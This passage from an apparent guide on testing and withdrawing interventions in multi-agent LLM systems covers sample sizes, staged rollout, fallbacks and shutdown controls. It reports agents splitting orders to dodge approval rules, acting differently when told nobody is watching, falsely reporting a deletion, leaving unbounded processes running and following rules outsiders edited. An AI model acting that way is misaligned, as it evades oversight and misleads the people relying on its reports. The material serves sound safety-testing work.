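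Agents with more money can also buy more influence over what the others learn, and an agent could withhold an expected reward to force a concession. When agents have authority over others, a private reward for a favourable decision is a bribe. It is unclear whether the method would work with language-model agents, because the agent giving the reward has to predict how the recipient will learn.

Peer rewards are therefore most promising for groups whose members mainly harm one another, like the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue. Rival sellers would need a planner or regulator that could see the payments between them and block those that raise prices.

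## Testing an intervention and deciding when to withdraw it

A planner can look for most of the harms described in the previous section before an intervention affects real users. Suppose the planner proposes a per-request fee that rises with demand, to stop agents from flooding a job queue like Anthropic's. The test has seven steps, and before each one the planner should decide which results would make it stop.

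### Setting the target and recording the group

The first step is to write down the target, the harms to watch and a limit for each. For the queue, the target could be that the system stays at least 90% busy and receives no more than three requests per completed job. The harms could include urgent jobs waiting a long time and agents with small budgets getting nothing done. At least one measure should stay out of the fee calculation as an independent check. If that check can't measure a serious harm, or the people affected reject the target, the work should stop at this step.

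In the second step, the planner runs the group without the fee for long enough to see whether the flooding passes by itself. If it does, the group doesn't need an intervention. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, suggest further comparisons, such as comparing the group with a human team or a single agent doing the same work. The single agent is worth trying early, because if it does as well as the group, the planner may not need a group.

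Planners often use another language model to read the logs and label failures. Reid and colleagues advise checking its labels against human ones, and checking again whenever the task, an underlying model or the links between agents change. For the queue, the planner should count requests in the server's records rather than rely on the agents' accounts.

### Comparing it with a cheap alternative

A fixed limit on each agent's requests might work as well as the fee and would need almost no resources to run. The third step is to compare the fee, the limit and no intervention from the same starting conditions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly compared a written prohibition with their governance graph. If the fee doesn't clearly work better than the limit, the planner should replace the fee with the limit.

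Small tests rarely give a clear answer. Five severe failures in 90 runs is a rate of 5.6%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 12%. Suppose the fixed limit led to nine severe failures in 90 runs and the fee led to five in 90. The fee's true effect on the failure rate could then be anything from a reduction of 12 percentage points to an increase of 3. The planner would need about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 10% to 5%.

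A test with no severe failures is also limited evidence that the failure rate is low. If the true rate were 3%, 90 runs would still produce no severe failures about 6% of the time. After such a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, or 3.3% for 90 runs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a severe failure. For a system that runs 1,000 times a month, a 3% rate would mean an average of 30 severe failures a month.

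Reid and colleagues therefore recommend looking for rare failures by deliberately creating problems, such as a broken tool or a hostile agent. This shows what can go wrong much sooner than repeated tests under normal conditions, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

### Why the run is the unit to count

Adding agents to each run doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because agents in the same run influence one another. Suppose each of the 90 runs has ten agents, and in five runs all ten collude. That makes 50 colluding agents out of 900, which is again 5.6%. Treating the 900 agents as independent would give an interval of about 4% to 7%. But in each run either all ten agents collude or none do, so observing ten agents gives no more information than observing one. The planner still has only 90 independent observations, and the correct interval is still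 2% to 12%.

When agents in a run are only partly alike, the effective number of observations is approximately

total agents / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of agents per run and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. With ten agents per run and ρ = 0.2, 900 agents are worth about 320 independent ones. Since the planner rarely knows ρ in advance, the safest method is to give each run one result. Rounds within a run have the same problem, because what happens in one affects the next.

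The runs must also be separate, because they aren't independent if their agents can read the same memory files or message board. Combining different kinds of runs can hide problems too. If the 90 runs cover six combinations of models, with 15 runs each, a combination with no severe failures could still have a true severe-failure rate of up to 18%.

### Changing the group and letting it adapt

The fourth step is to vary the group's size and its mix of models. Reid and colleagues suggest increasing the number of agents to look for tipping points, and rewording prompts without changing their meaning to check that the results hold. The planner should test the group size it expects to deploy and some larger ones. If the fee makes things worse at any size or mix the planner expects to use, the planner should withdraw the fee or limit it to the groups in which it worked.

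The fifth step gives the agents time to adapt to the intervention. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary retailer with one agent that keeps shelves stocked and another that conserves cash. The cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. If a test had ended before the first split order, the approval rule would have looked successful.

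Agents in the queue might avoid the fee by combining several jobs into one request or opening extra accounts. The planner should run the test for several times as long as the group first took to settle, and reward some agents for finding ways around the fee. If the harms return while the planner's main score still looks good, the planner should stop and redesign the fee.

Agents may also behave better when they think someone is watching. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a follow-up written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest testing this by changing only what the prompt says about monitoring, so that agents are told in some runs that they are being evaluated and in others that no monitoring is active. If agents flood the queue more often when they believe nobody is watching, the earlier results probably make the fee look safer than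 it is.

### Switching it off

In the sixth step, the planner makes several copies of a group that has settled under the fee. It removes the fee from half the copies and keeps it in the rest, to separate the effect of removing the fee from changes that would have happened anyway. The fee should stay off for at least as long as the group took to respond to it, which would have been about 120 steps in the language-model tax economy.

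Agents' memory can make an intervention's effect look more permanent than it is. An agent that has written in its notes that requests cost money may keep holding back long after the fee is removed, then flood the queue once it loses those notes. The planner should therefore repeat the test of removing the fee with new agents that have never paid it.

Deleting a memory file may not be enough to create such an agent, so starting a new agent is safer than editing an old one. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that removed researchers' names from its memory files but still had them in its current conversation.

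If switching off the fee leaves the group worse off than it was before the test, the planner should not proceed until it has a fallback that prevents this. Otherwise, any fault that stops the planner could leave the group worse off than if it had never had a planner.

### Introducing it in stages

The last step is to bring the intervention into use gradually. The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues sets out four stages. For the queue fee, they could look like this:

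| Stage | Setting | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Real agents, imitation queue | The fee no longer beats the fixed limit |
| Sandbox | Realistic tools and memory on an isolated server | A fault in one agent spreads through the group |
| Pilot | A few real users, with close human supervision | Results differ from the sandbox and nobody can explain why |
| Full deployment | All users, with monitoring | A harm passes the limit set in the first step |

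Reid and colleagues advise investigating any disagreement between stages before continuing. They also point out that a pilot can hide coordination problems because people supervise it more closely than they will the full system. The planner should reduce supervision to its normal level before the pilot ends and check that the results hold.

Their 2026 guide recommends starting the sandbox with few agents and a small set of actions. Testers then introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a late reply or contradictory results from two tools, and measure whether the group keeps the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

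The same guide suggests testing human supervisors by slipping known errors into the work they review. Suppose they catch 18 of 20 errors when they have plenty of time, but only 9 of 20 at the workload they will face in deployment. The planner should then slow the agents down or add reviewers before continuing.

### What simulations miss

The 2025 guide suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and deployment. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 3, the planner would expect 6% to fail in deployment. The factor should be larger for complex settings, but the planner has to judge how large. If no simulated runs fail, the estimate stays at zero whatever the factor. The planner could instead multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. After 90 runs without a failure, that limit is about 3.3%, so a factor of 3 would give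 about 10%.

*Agents of Chaos* shows what kinds of failure a simple simulation can miss. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them. Several of the failures would affect a planner directly:

- False reports: an agent that had agreed to delete a secret email wiped its own email setup and reported success. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.
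- Processes that never end: a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and declared the job complete.
- Growing storage: agents kept an ever-longer file of their conversations with a researcher. After she sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, the email server stopped working.
- Rules that outsiders can change: a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a set of rules in an online document, then edited the document. The agent refused the new instructions about half the time but gave in after he reworded them. It also shared the document with other agents.
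- Checks that prove nothing: two agents received a warning that someone had hijacked their owner's account. They asked that same account whether it was genuine, then treated each other's agreement as further support.

A sandbox needs realistic tools and lasting memory, and should run for days, because a simulation in which agents choose from a short menu and forget everything afterwards would miss most of these failures. The planner should also compare the agents' reports with the actual state of the system, and look for programs still running after the test ends.

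Shapira and colleagues give no failure rates because they set out to show that such failures can occur. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to agents, so a better-protected system might avoid some of the problems.

A few failed attacks are not good evidence of safety. Several researchers failed to fool an agent by posing as its owner, but the attack worked in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts.

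### When no single organisation governs the agents

The 2025 guide assumes that one organisation controls every agent and can assemble the whole group for a test. In the 2026 guide, Reid and colleagues also consider agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority.

Under shared rules, no participant can test the whole system alone, because it can't inspect or copy the others' agents. The guide recommends that the rules require every organisation to take part in joint tests in a shared environment. A marketplace could make this a condition of entry. If joint tests aren't possible, an organisation can build stand-ins for the other agents, for example from copies of its own. Tests with stand-ins give weaker evidence, particularly about collusion, because copies tend to act alike.

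An organisation can't know which agents its own will meet on the open internet, so the guide advises testing its agents against capable, hostile opponents. Results also go out of date, since a booking agent that does well among a handful of similar agents could be competing with dozens six months later. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly and checking whether the agent's behaviour has drifted. The organisation can test and withdraw measures that affect its own agents, but it can't run a switch-off test on the whole group.

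The Gradient Institute wrote both guides, so their agreement on staged testing is not independent support for it.

### Deciding whether to withdraw

Once the intervention is in use, the planner can repeat the switch-off test on a small part of the real group and decide whether to withdraw the intervention based on how that part behaves without it. The criteria below are rules of thumb drawn from the steering experiments.

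**The behaviour persists unaided.** The planner can withdraw the intervention if the group stays within its limits for the whole switch-off period, including after new agents join. The planner should also check how large a disturbance the group can absorb. In the stag hunt from the first section, suppose 95 of 100 agents hunt stag. If the owner replaces 20 randomly chosen agents with newcomers that hunt hare, about 76 stag hunters remain, just above the 75% threshold. Replacing 25 would leave about 71, and the group would shift towards hunting hare.

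Good behaviour after an intervention is switched off can also mean that it never had any effect. If groups without the fee behaved just as well in the runs from the second step, the planner should withdraw the fee but not claim a success.

Even if 20 separate groups all keep behaving well in tests, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 14%, so the planner should continue monitoring and keep the intervention ready to restart.

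**The behaviour needs occasional correction.** The planner can put the intervention on standby and restart it when the group approaches the point of no return. In the stag hunt, it could resume the payment of 3.5 for hunting stag alone when the share of stag hunters falls to 80%, and stop once the share passes 95%. Under the growth rule used earlier, each correction would take six rounds and cost about 2.2 per agent. The gap between the two levels keeps the planner from constantly switching the payment on and off. If corrections become more frequent or more expensive, standby is no longer enough and the planner should find out why.

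**If the behaviour collapses**, the planner should restore the intervention and treat it as permanent, with a budget and a backup. Low spending on the intervention is not a reason to withdraw it, as the collapse in Baumann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma showed. If nobody can commit to running it permanently, the planner needs to change the rules so that the behaviour can last without it. If that isn't possible, the planner should reduce the number of agents or what they can do before withdrawing the intervention.

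The planner should also withdraw an intervention that pushes a harm past its limit, even if the intervention achieves its target. It should then switch to the fallback at once instead of phasing the intervention out gradually.

### Preparing for a planner that fails

The simple alternative from the third step can often serve as the fallback. For example, if the queue's fee stops updating, the server could automatically impose the fixed limit on requests. This rule should run on a separate system from the planner, so that one fault doesn't disable both.

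People also need the authority to stop agents, take away their tools and reverse their actions, as the 2026 guide recommends. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because any agents it started can keep running. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown order down to all of those agents, and giving each agent a time limit in case the order doesn't arrive. Capping the number of agents and how much they can spend limits the damage in the meantime.

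The guide proposes automatic *circuit breakers* for a shared resource. These slow agents down when total use passes one level and pause them at a higher one. It advises keeping these levels secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. A delay before a deal between agents becomes final gives people time to cancel it.

No operator can currently halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, according to Reid and colleagues, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. A planner whose agents work on other companies' platforms should therefore limit in advance what those agents can buy, promise or change there.

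The planner's owner should rehearse the fallback by switching the planner off without warning, first in the sandbox and then in the pilot. The rehearsal should measure how long the group takes to cause harm and how long people take to respond. One of the polling programs in Anthropic's queue could send 27,000 requests in 15 minutes, so if the staff need that long to react, the fixed limit has to take effect automatically.
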